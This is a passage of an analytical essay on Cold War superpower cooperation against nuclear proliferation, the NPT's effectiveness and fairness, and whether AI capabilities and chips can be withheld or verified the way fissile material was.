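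President Kennedy inherited a more ambitious plan, later called the Multilateral Force, for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. Supporters hoped a share in the fleet would satisfy the West Germans. Soviet leaders, whose country had fought Germany in two world wars, saw the plan as a step toward a German bomb.

### Kennedy's soundings over China

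By 1963 American officials expected China to test a bomb soon, and some considered using force to prevent it. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting about the test ban negotiations in his diary for 21 June. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a passage that the State Department left out of its published record, about an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear sites. A remark at a meeting is weak evidence of a plan, but Kennedy did raise the Chinese programme with Moscow.

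The following month Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and played down the danger. Helping the United States attack a communist country would have been awkward for him in any case, since China was already accusing him of selling out to the Americans.

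Harriman explained in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he was taking the opportunity to "hammer away at China". But if he pressed further, the Soviets would probably bring up American nuclear weapons in Europe and the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet, and he would have to retreat. The United States might have traded help in keeping West Germany away from nuclear weapons for Soviet help against China, but Washington was not yet ready to give up the fleet and Moscow was not ready to attack China.

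President Johnson's advisers tried again in September 1964. They had decided against an unprovoked American attack but were willing to explore joint action with the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one three weeks later.

### The test ban as a barrier

A ban on nuclear tests was a milder way to hold newcomers back. The superpowers had stopped testing once before, from 1958 to 1961, while they negotiated a permanent ban. CNA attributes the failure of that pause largely to disagreement over inspection. Many American scientists had expected seismic sensors to detect any cheating, but the last American tests before the pause suggested that underground explosions would be easier to hide than they had thought. Washington therefore demanded many inspections on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev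 would accept no more than three a year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even that offer. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks, Harriman and his British counterpart, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing. They said they would accept a ban without inspectors if it covered only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where other countries could detect explosions from a distance. The three governments initialled a treaty on those terms ten days later.

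The ban was harder on a country without the bomb than on the superpowers, because an underground test requires a deep shaft and instruments that a beginner may not have. Siracusa counts the effort to ban testing among the pillars in *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*.

But the ban did not bind the newcomers that worried the superpowers most. China refused to join. Its statement of 31 July, summarised in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, called instead for destroying all nuclear weapons and for a conference of world leaders to discuss it. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev was counting on a Chinese refusal. If nearly every other country signed, China would look isolated, which would help Khrushchev against Mao in their struggle to lead the communist movement.

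Kennedy took a softer line with France, which had tested its first bomb in 1960. Within a month of sounding out Moscow about stopping another new nuclear power, he hinted at helping France. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* mentions a letter to President de Gaulle that referred to possible American nuclear assistance, and Kennedy decided to keep the wording vague. He also wanted Harriman to urge the Soviets to say nothing if de Gaulle publicly refused to sign, which de Gaulle did.

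The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that after the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years and the superpowers routinely tested underground. India and South Africa joined the treaty, but it allowed underground tests. India carried one out in 1974, and South Africa prepared for one in 1977. The ban could make a first bomb harder to test, but a determined government could get round it.

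### Trading the NATO fleet for a treaty

Diplomats had discussed a non-proliferation treaty since the late 1950s. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), they did so mainly because they feared that more nuclear states would mean more nuclear wars. But for several years the superpowers could not agree on what counted as proliferation. Gromyko, now foreign minister, began by demanding that both German states be free of nuclear weapons, which would have ended American nuclear sharing with West Germany. The United States wanted a treaty that left room for the Multilateral Force.

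In *The Nuclear Non-Protestation Treaty*, a critical history, Watkins blames the American position for holding up the talks for four years. She explains that Washington was reluctant to drop the fleet because it was competing with France for West German loyalty and feared that France and West Germany would otherwise build nuclear weapons together.

In October 1964 the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev, and two days later China tested its bomb. The new leaders in Moscow soon said that a NATO nuclear force was incompatible with a non-proliferation treaty, so Washington had to choose between the two. Johnson's Gilpatric Committee unanimously favoured a treaty. CNA recounts that the committee advised putting strong pressure on seven countries to join, including the American allies West Germany, France and Japan, without waiting for a decision on the NATO force.

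Johnson was already losing interest in the Multilateral Force. He had supported it because "I thought Kennedy was for it", but Kennedy had privately wanted to be rid of it. Some State Department officials still saw the proposed fleet as a step toward a united Europe, and Johnson could not withdraw the offer to West Germany without replacing it. In 1965 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed what became the Nuclear Planning Group, in which NATO defence ministers would discuss how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. This would give West Germany a say in planning without giving it a share in the weapons.

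The Soviet position softened gradually. In October 1965 Dobrynin spoke of preventing the "further spread" of nuclear weapons, which suggested that Moscow might tolerate existing arrangements. Gromyko at first also objected to the planning group, but by June 1966 Dobrynin indicated that Moscow could live with it and with the American weapons already in West Germany. That October Gromyko insisted that no nuclear state could transfer warheads to a non-nuclear state or to an alliance that included one.

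The two governments agreed on the wording of Article I in November 1966, and it hardly changed before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The ban on transfers does not mention American weapons stationed in allied countries under American control, so both sides could treat them as permitted.

The United States gave up the Multilateral Force and with it the idea that a united Europe might one day fire American-supplied weapons without American consent. The Soviet Union dropped its demand to remove American weapons from West Germany in return for a promise that West Germany would never control any. CNA thinks the agreement lasted because it confirmed what was already in place, so neither superpower gained on the other. Cheating would also have been hard to hide, since nobody can set up a multinational nuclear fleet in secret.

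West Germany had more at stake than most countries, but the superpowers settled Article I between themselves. CNA says they gave their allies "a respectful hearing but not a veto". Bunk, a history website, likens the early treaty to a white picket fence because several other countries of concern declined to join: France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

### Moscow's soundings over China

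In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Soviet officials also sounded out communist governments in Eastern Europe about such an attack.

Moscow was now asking about an attack and Washington was unwilling, the reverse of their positions in 1963. President Nixon was thinking about opening relations with China, and he told his advisers that letting the Soviet Union crush China would be against American interests. In September the State Department said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a massive breach of the peace. China agreed to border talks soon afterwards. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet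 Union was seriously considering an attack or only trying to frighten China into negotiating.

An attack in 1969 would have come too late to prevent proliferation, because China had already tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The episode is better evidence of what can stop two rivals from colluding. A nuclear-armed China that worried the Soviet Union had become useful to the United States.

### The suppliers' group and the Kalahari site

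India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Bidgood compares what American officials learned from the test to what the Soviet Union had learned from helping China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began meeting in London in 1975.

France was the hardest exporter to win over, because it was outside the treaty. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of historical research on non-proliferation, describes how Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, worked to bring France in. He had to settle for rules that every exporter could accept. West Germany was difficult too, agreeing to a large nuclear deal with Brazil in 1975 and later resisting President Carter's pressure to cancel it.

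The Soviet Union regularly supported strict export rules, and according to Bidgood it sided with the United States more often than France, West Germany and Japan did. Supporting such rules was probably easier for Moscow than for Washington, which had to quarrel with its own allies over their exports. During much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, senior American and Soviet officials also met every six months to discuss non-proliferation. They kept cooperating even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

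The two countries acted together most directly against South Africa in 1977. South Africa had dug two shafts for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and a Soviet reconnaissance satellite passed over them on 3 and 4 July. The Soviet Union told the United States about the site on 6 August. American satellites had also photographed it on 4 July, though Bidgood says it is unclear when anyone analysed the pictures. The Soviet Union probably put one of its spies in South Africa at risk by sharing what it knew.

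Both superpowers then worked to stop the test. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had denied any intention of developing nuclear explosives, and the test did not take place. The United States had risked losing South Africa's help in settling conflicts in Rhodesia and Namibia. The Soviet Union passed up part of a propaganda opportunity. Its newspapers accused the West of helping South Africa get the bomb, but an American ambassador called Gromyko's remarks at the United Nations "careful and moderate". The superpowers did this while they were backing opposite sides in the Horn of Africa and their own arms talks were stalled.

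South Africa built six bombs in secret over the following years. The pressure had prevented a test but had not ended the programme.

### Exceptions for friends

Each superpower was more tolerant when the country seeking a bomb was useful to it. In 1969 Nixon reached an understanding with Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that Israel would neither test its nuclear weapons nor announce that it had them. The United States later sought similar restraint from South Africa and Pakistan.

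The study of these cases by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, reviewed in Maddux and Macdonald, describes the deals as a continuation of non-proliferation policy. An open test might have led neighbouring countries to start their own programmes, so it was worth preventing even after a country had the bomb. Nuti sees the deals as exceptions that Washington made for more urgent Cold War aims. Both explanations could be true, since a secret bomb alarmed fewer neighbours and also spared Washington having to punish a friend.

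Soviet treatment of India also changed with circumstances. According to research by Balazs Szalontai that Nuti cites, Indian criticism of the treaty annoyed Moscow in 1967 and 1968 because Moscow feared it might encourage West Germany to refuse to join. West Germany had signed by 1974, which is partly why Moscow let India's nuclear test that year pass.

### Unruly allies or fear of West Germany?

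Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers turned against proliferation because of trouble with newly nuclear allies. Nuti attributes the turn to Soviet striking power and Moscow's fear of West Germany. Some evidence supports each account.

Soviet policy toward China fits Coe and Vaynman's argument best, but not perfectly. Moscow cut off its help in 1959, when China was already an unruly ally but still five years from having a bomb. In 1963 and 1964, when the two countries were openly hostile, Moscow still declined to act with the United States against the Chinese programme. France fits less well. Kennedy was hinting at nuclear help for de Gaulle three years after the first French test, and France did not leave NATO's military command until 1966, when the superpowers were close to agreeing on Article I.

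The treaty negotiations fit Nuti's account better. Soviet diplomats kept raising the issue of West Germany, the talks stalled over a fleet with West German crews, and Moscow agreed to a text once it was confident that the fleet plan had been abandoned. Nuti's argument also helps explain why Washington gave up the fleet, since sharing control of nuclear weapons became much riskier once the Soviet Union could hit American cities. The French general Pierre Gallois, whom Nuti cites, had predicted this. He thought the United States should help its European allies get the bomb anyway, to keep the Soviet Union under pressure, but Washington considered this too dangerous.

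Strategic parity is a slightly misleading name for this change, because the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1963. The change required only that the Soviet Union could do terrible damage. The United States also worried more about China than about West Germany. In February 1964 Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Dobrynin that China was the primary American concern, and the Chinese nuclear test that October made a treaty more urgent in Washington. Nuti allows for this by naming the spread of nuclear technology to countries such as China and India as a second reason for the American change.

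The suppliers' group and the Kalahari episode had little to do with West Germany or with newly nuclear allies, so neither account of the origins helps much to explain them. But both cases resemble the collusion in Coe and Vaynman's model, since the superpowers shared information and neither tried to win over the country under pressure. Bidgood suggests that the treaty itself had made such cooperation easier.

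Nuti also objects that the model sorts countries into nuclear and non-nuclear, and that it doesn't account enough for how policy changed over time. Israel had weapons that it did not acknowledge, and Moscow's attitude to India depended on events in Germany and China. Judging by the negotiations, Soviet fear of West Germany probably did most to shape the treaty's terms, and China's nuclear test explains much of the American hurry to get a treaty. Trouble with allies may matter more in explaining why both superpowers kept enforcing the treaty after West Germany signed.

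## Did barring others work, and who bore the cost?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991. More than thirty countries have considered building nuclear weapons at some point, according to *Durable institution under fire*, so about two-thirds of them never did.

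Officials once expected many more countries to get nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower thought further spread was inevitable, according to evidence discussed in a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. But Kennedy was describing what could happen if his policy failed, and some countries with the industry to build a bomb may never have wanted one.

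### What treaty membership can't prove

Nearly every country has now joined the treaty. No member has built a bomb while under its inspections, and only North Korea has left, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. This record is less impressive than it sounds because Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea developed much of what it needed for a bomb while it was a member, left in 2003 and tested one in 2006.

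A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, describes three kinds of country that might join the treaty. The first never wanted the bomb, so it gives up nothing by joining. The second wants the bomb but joins under pressure from its allies, and inspections then make a weapons programme difficult. In the third, a new government wants the bomb but has inherited the treaty from its predecessor, and leaving would reveal its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two. Researchers can't easily tell the three apart, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it.

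Researchers cannot assign countries to the treaty at random, as an ideal experiment would, and their data are poor. Nobody knows exactly when some secret programmes began or ended, and so few countries have built a bomb that reclassifying one or two can change a result. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed thirteen statistical studies. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

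In 2016 Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to reduce the problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year and compared members with non-members that looked similar. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

This is probably the best estimate available, but it depends on how similar the matched countries were. The similarity that matters most is how much each government privately wanted a bomb, which researchers cannot measure directly. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still make the treaty look more effective than it was.

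The estimate also doesn't separate the treaty's effect from that of the threats behind it. A country that relies on American trade and troops has reasons both to join the treaty and to avoid a weapons programme. Some of the difference between members and non-members may therefore come from fear of losing American support.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that sanctions on nuclear programmes seem to fail most of the time because their successes are hard to see. Suppose ten governments are tempted to start a programme. Eight rely on the United States for trade or protection, expect sanctions and drop the idea. The other two have little to lose, so they start programmes and continue them after Washington imposes sanctions. The threat of sanctions has stopped eight of the ten governments, but anyone who counts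 only the sanctions imposed will find two failures and no successes.

Miller tested this argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions episodes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. In his account, the threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress had passed laws requiring them and the government had begun to impose them regularly. From then on, the threat deterred countries from starting programmes, but sanctions did not halt programmes already under way. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did afterwards.

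The timing fits, but other things changed in the same years. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer of Miller's book, points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports in the mid-1970s. The treaty was also gaining members, and several of the countries most interested in a bomb had already tried to get one. Macdonald finds Miller's case for sanctions convincing, but thinks their effect is hard to separate from that of other factors.

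If Miller is right, sanctions have mainly restrained America's friends. Taiwan depended on American protection, whereas North Korea had almost no American trade or aid to lose when it began its programme. A leading state may therefore have the least economic leverage over the hostile governments it most wants to stop.

The Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, summarises another study that found a similar pattern. The study tracked countries through stages that included starting a programme, getting the bomb and giving up. It found that the non-proliferation regime (the treaty and the inspections, export rules and threats that support it) discouraged countries from starting a programme but made those that already had one less likely to abandon it.

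This could mean that only very determined governments start a programme when they expect sanctions, or that governments see little reason to give up a programme because they doubt that stopping would end their punishment. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, warned that the United States had punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their programmes. Libya agreed to give up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

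### How much did Soviet help matter?

Coe and Vaynman provide another kind of evidence, data on how the superpowers treated holdouts and violators. Coe reports in Saunders and colleagues that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed any other country getting the bomb, including some that never pursued one but seemed interested or able.

These data show that the superpowers tried to enforce the rules, but not how many bombs they prevented. Coe and Vaynman infer from their model that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation. The model may also explain why some studies find little effect. If the superpowers also press countries outside the treaty, and those countries give in, members and non-members will behave alike even though the regime has restrained both.

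Coe thinks Miller's book neglects the Soviet Union. Miller argues that the Chinese and Indian tests convinced Washington that each country that got the bomb would lead others to get it, so it could no longer make exceptions for friends. Coe replies that the United States stopped most countries from getting the bomb even after six others had it, so this effect cannot have been very strong. That leaves the question of why Washington did not let a few more friends have the bomb while stopping everyone else.

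Coe argues that if the United States had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for nuclear help. Later officials feared that a South Korean bomb would prompt the Soviet Union or China to arm North Korea. Neither superpower would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over their allies.

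The two explanations are more compatible than this dispute suggests, because Soviet restraint may have been part of what made American threats effective.

Miller and Coe also disagree about rewards, which Miller considers less effective than sanctions. Coe doubts there is much difference in principle, since an offer of a billion dollars for abstaining should change a government's calculation about as much as a threat to take away a billion. A reward costs the leading state money, while a sanction puts more of the burden on the target.

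### When one country's cheating encourages others

Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) calls the non-proliferation regime a surprising success. His earlier *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* tested his idea about track records on violations of non-proliferation rules and found strong support for it.

Governments differ in how much compliance they require from others, so a little cheating can spread. Suppose a treaty has 100 members. Seventy will comply whatever happens, twenty will comply if they expect at least 90 countries to do so, and ten will comply if they expect at least 85 to. If everyone expects full compliance, all 100 comply. Suppose rumours of cheating then lower the expected number to 88. The twenty start to cheat, which leaves 80, and then the ten follow. Only 70 countries still comply, even if the rumours were false.

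This gives the leading state a reason to punish a violation by a country that poses little danger itself. But stricter American enforcement could also explain Kaplow's result. It might lead several countries to stop cheating at about the same time, which would make them look as though they were following one another.

These studies support the view that the regime reduced the number of countries that started weapons programmes. They leave much more doubt about the size of the reduction and how much of it came from the treaty rather than from American and Soviet pressure.

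### Exceptions for useful countries

The United States was lenient toward countries it needed, such as Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan. In October 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left, it cut off most of its aid to Pakistan because of the nuclear programme it had tolerated. By then Pakistan could already build a bomb.

*A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) names seven exceptions besides Pakistan: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, India, Iran, Israel and South Africa. Each kept at least workable relations with Washington for long periods despite suspicions about its nuclear plans, and American officials saw each as useful in resisting communism. Three of the seven eventually built nuclear weapons.

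Historians disagree about how far the United States gave way. Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald, thinks American pressure on Israel, South Africa and Pakistan not to test or reveal their weapons did some good. It helped keep South Africa from revealing its bombs before it decided to dismantle them, and it may have prevented a more open nuclear rivalry in the Middle East. But Macdonald suspects Washington would have done more if these countries had been less valuable to it. For example, it could have refused to sell F-4 fighter aircraft to Israel unless Israel joined the treaty.

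India got the most generous exception. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, which had tested more bombs in 1998 and still refused to join the treaty. Washington wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. Countries that had given up the bomb and accepted inspections of all their nuclear activities could reasonably ask what they had gained, since India now had access to the same trade and kept its weapons.

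### Who paid, and was it fair?

For states without the bomb, the regime's main burdens were forgoing the weapon and letting inspectors into their nuclear plants. The five recognised nuclear states had to do neither. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. Many other governments called it discriminatory and said it gave them too little protection against nuclear attack.

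India objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibited new arsenals while allowing existing ones to grow. It wanted a treaty that placed obligations on nuclear and non-nuclear states alike. After India's tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement nuclear apartheid. India had an obvious interest in saying so, but the treaty does allow some countries weapons that it forbids to others.

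Sanctions also hurt people who had no part in the decision to seek a bomb. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations imposed an embargo on Iraq and kept most of the embargo in place until 2003, largely to make sure Iraq disarmed. Ordinary Iraqis became much poorer, while Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

Defenders of the treaty reply that a country without the bomb gains when its neighbours don't have it either. Argentina itself is an example. It and Brazil were rivals with advanced nuclear programmes, and each worried about what the other might build. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty was still as discriminatory as it had been in 1968, but each country had more to gain from the other's restraint than from building its own bomb.

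This reply is less convincing for India, which would have given up the bomb while the treaty let China, the neighbour that worried it most, keep nuclear weapons. Pakistan was in a similar position once India had tested. How much a country gains from mutual restraint depends on where it is, and the countries that stood to gain least were among those that stayed out.

The reply also does not justify the privileges of the five. Argentina and Brazil could have trusted each other just as well if the United States had disarmed. Someone had to enforce the rules, but enforcement relied largely on trade, aid and conventional forces, which the superpowers would have had without nuclear weapons. A stronger defence is that the superpowers would never have agreed to a treaty that required them to disarm first, so the choice was between an unequal treaty and none.

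Unfairness can also make a treaty less effective. *Durable institution under fire* cites research suggesting that governments are more likely to keep agreements they consider fair. Many non-nuclear states were so dissatisfied with the slow pace of disarmament that they negotiated a complete ban on nuclear weapons. The ban took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### American dominance after the Cold War

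Craig and colleagues argue that American dominance after the Soviet collapse strengthened the non-proliferation regime, though some scholars had expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. The United States no longer needed its friends' help against Moscow, so it no longer had to excuse their nuclear programmes. Countries that had relied on Soviet protection lost it, and neutral countries could no longer threaten to change sides.

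In their view, the United States also had a stronger motive because, with no comparable rival left, nuclear weapons in smaller states were the main threat to its freedom of action. In the 1960s it had supplied West Germany, Italy and Turkey with nuclear-capable missiles, but in 1987 it and six other rich countries agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a heavy payload 300 kilometres or more. The UN Security Council called proliferation a threat to international peace in 1992, and the IAEA approved stricter inspections in 1997.

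The missile agreement came before the Soviet collapse, so dominance can't explain everything. Craig and colleagues reply that the balance of power was already changing. In early 1987 a State Department memorandum warned that the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles to smaller countries could reduce the influence of both superpowers.

Their main evidence is the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, which the superpowers together had been unable to achieve in the 1960s. Most members wanted any extension to depend on progress toward disarmament. That condition would have given them some leverage over the nuclear states, but they would lose it once the treaty was permanent. The United States and several allies pressured individual governments and exploited divisions among their opponents. The conference adopted goals for disarmament, including a complete ban on nuclear tests, but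 the extension did not depend on meeting them.

Craig and colleagues conclude that the United States was protecting its own power rather than providing a benefit to the world. They argue that if it had mainly wanted a strong treaty, it could have won willing support by promising more on disarmament. But a government can sincerely want fewer nuclear states without wanting to give up its own weapons. The events of 1995 are better evidence that the United States could impose its terms than of why it wanted the treaty.

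Dominance also failed to stop some states from getting nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested them in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, when the United States was by far the strongest country. But if Craig and colleagues are right, one dominant state can prevent much of the spread of nuclear weapons without colluding with a rival, as Gheorghe's theory also predicts.

### Three rivals

The United States now has two large nuclear rivals, Russia and China, and both have grown closer to countries it wants to restrain. Both backed UN sanctions on North Korea, and Russia played a leading part in the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Russia has since begun buying weapons from North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine. Petrovics reports that Russia no longer uses its influence to bring either country to nuclear talks, and that it is helping North Korea's space programme. China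 now imports more than twice as much Iranian oil as it did before 2020, and from 2018 it increasingly called for sanctions relief for North Korea.

The United States did much the same with Pakistan in the 1980s. Russia has no obvious reason to want more nuclear-armed neighbours, but it needs ammunition more urgently.

American decisions also contributed to the breakdown. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Petrovics dates the first decline in Russian cooperation to the American withdrawal and most of the collapse to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Rivalry probably did the most damage, but the withdrawal also gave any government considering a similar deal less reason to trust an American promise.

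In 2022 Russia blocked agreement at a conference to review the treaty. Russia and China have also rejected American demands that countries accept the stricter inspections introduced in 1997 before they can import nuclear technology and material.

Petrovics thinks Russia and China still have selfish reasons to cooperate, because some of the countries that could build a bomb most quickly if the regime failed are American allies close to their borders. In January 2026 she recommended that the United States accept a Russian offer of a one-year extension to New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. She also proposed better emergency communications and talks among all three powers about equal limits on some weapons. China has so far refused to discuss such limits.

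Equal limits would be arms control, and it is uncertain how much they would help non-proliferation. American and Soviet arsenals reached their combined peak in the mid-1980s, when few countries were starting programmes. The Cold War record suggests that the superpowers' protection and pressure mattered more to other countries than their warhead numbers. A deal among the three that left Russia protecting Iran and North Korea would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

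*Durable institution under fire* predicts that competition among several great powers will make the rules harder to update and enforce, though it could also give smaller states more influence over them. A country like Brazil might use that influence to get a fairer treaty. North Korea can use the competition to find a buyer for its weapons and a permanent member of the Security Council to veto action against it.

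## Can AI capabilities be withheld as the means to make a bomb were?

Much of nuclear non-proliferation consists of withholding the large, specialised plants that make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspecting the ones that exist. AI has no single ingredient that governments can guard in this way. An outsider can train its own model on bought or rented chips, steal a finished model, distil one by training on its outputs, or download an open-weight model.

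A leading state can try to close these routes alone or seek an agreement with its rival. An agreement needs a way to check that both sides are keeping it, and many attempts at arms control have failed over this requirement.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons even when doing so would save them money. A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this. But inspectors looking for banned weapons also see the condition of the army and the layout of its bases. A government with nothing illegal to hide may therefore still refuse them, for fear that its rival will use what they learn to attack it.

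In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before the next check, *g* what the weapon would be worth to the cheater and *k* the cost of trying, so that cheating is worth *λg* − *k*. Let *τ* be the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and *S* the most that the cheater can lose if the deal collapses. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

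(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λg* − *k*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *λ* is 10 percent, *g* is 100, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. Cheating is then worth 9, and to deter it inspectors must catch at least 39 percent of attempts. If the weapon were worth 200, they would have to catch 94 percent.

Closer inspection also reveals more targets. At some point the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If that point comes when inspections catch 60 percent of attempts to cheat, any detection rate between 39 and 60 percent will satisfy both sides. If it comes at 30 percent, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

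Iraq is their saddest example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes by 1996, but the United States could be sure of this only if inspectors searched the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and questioned the security office that had hidden the weapons and also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

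The superpowers got round the problem in 1987, when they banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. Its negotiators later devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Other limits needed no inspectors. In the 1920s a navy could count its rivals' new battleships through spies and newspapers, because each took years to build and was almost impossible to hide.

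These cases show that the trade-off can wreck a negotiation, but they don't show how often it is the main obstacle. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible.

### Where fissile material and AI fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. It rates 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look reveals more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy when the technology is widely used.

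| | Military and civilian uses look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles: limits are easiest to agree | Fissile material: limits need close inspection, which states can tolerate |
| Many uses | Warships: states rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons and, by their forecast, AI: limits almost always fail |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials who objected to inspections in 1967 feared that the Soviet Union would use them to steal secrets from West Germany's civilian nuclear industry, but they mentioned no wider military danger.

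AI has neither advantage. The same model can summarise medical records or pick out targets, and an inspector might need access to its inner workings to find out which it is doing. Its owner would be reluctant to give that access, because it could reveal secrets about many other products and weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and expect efforts to control AI to face insurmountable challenges.

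Their verdict on AI is a forecast, because their data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They also treat AI as one thing. Finished software probably belongs in the dead zone, but developers train the largest models in a few huge buildings full of specialised chips, and these buildings are somewhat more like enrichment plants. The forecast is therefore more convincing for limits on how armies use AI than for limits on how much computing power a developer may use to train it.

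The two scales are also useful for thinking about denial without an agreement, although Vaynman and Volpe don't apply them to it. A state that withholds technology on its own doesn't have to reveal its secrets. But if military and civilian uses look alike, it will have trouble selling to civilian buyers while refusing military ones. And if the technology is used throughout the economy, refusing both kinds of buyer means giving up a lot of trade.

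### Chips, bought or rented

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's chips, and American export controls cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

Until January 2026 the United States normally refused licences to sell chips as good as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must keep unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely. The seller may sell China at most half as many of each product as it has shipped to American customers.

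House records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Tencent, which runs China's most popular messaging app, got permission to buy 150,000. The Pentagon had listed Tencent since January 2025 among companies it accuses of aiding China's military, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. One American department was therefore licensing sales to a company that another considered a military risk, and such disagreements are hard to settle when the same chips have both civilian and military uses.

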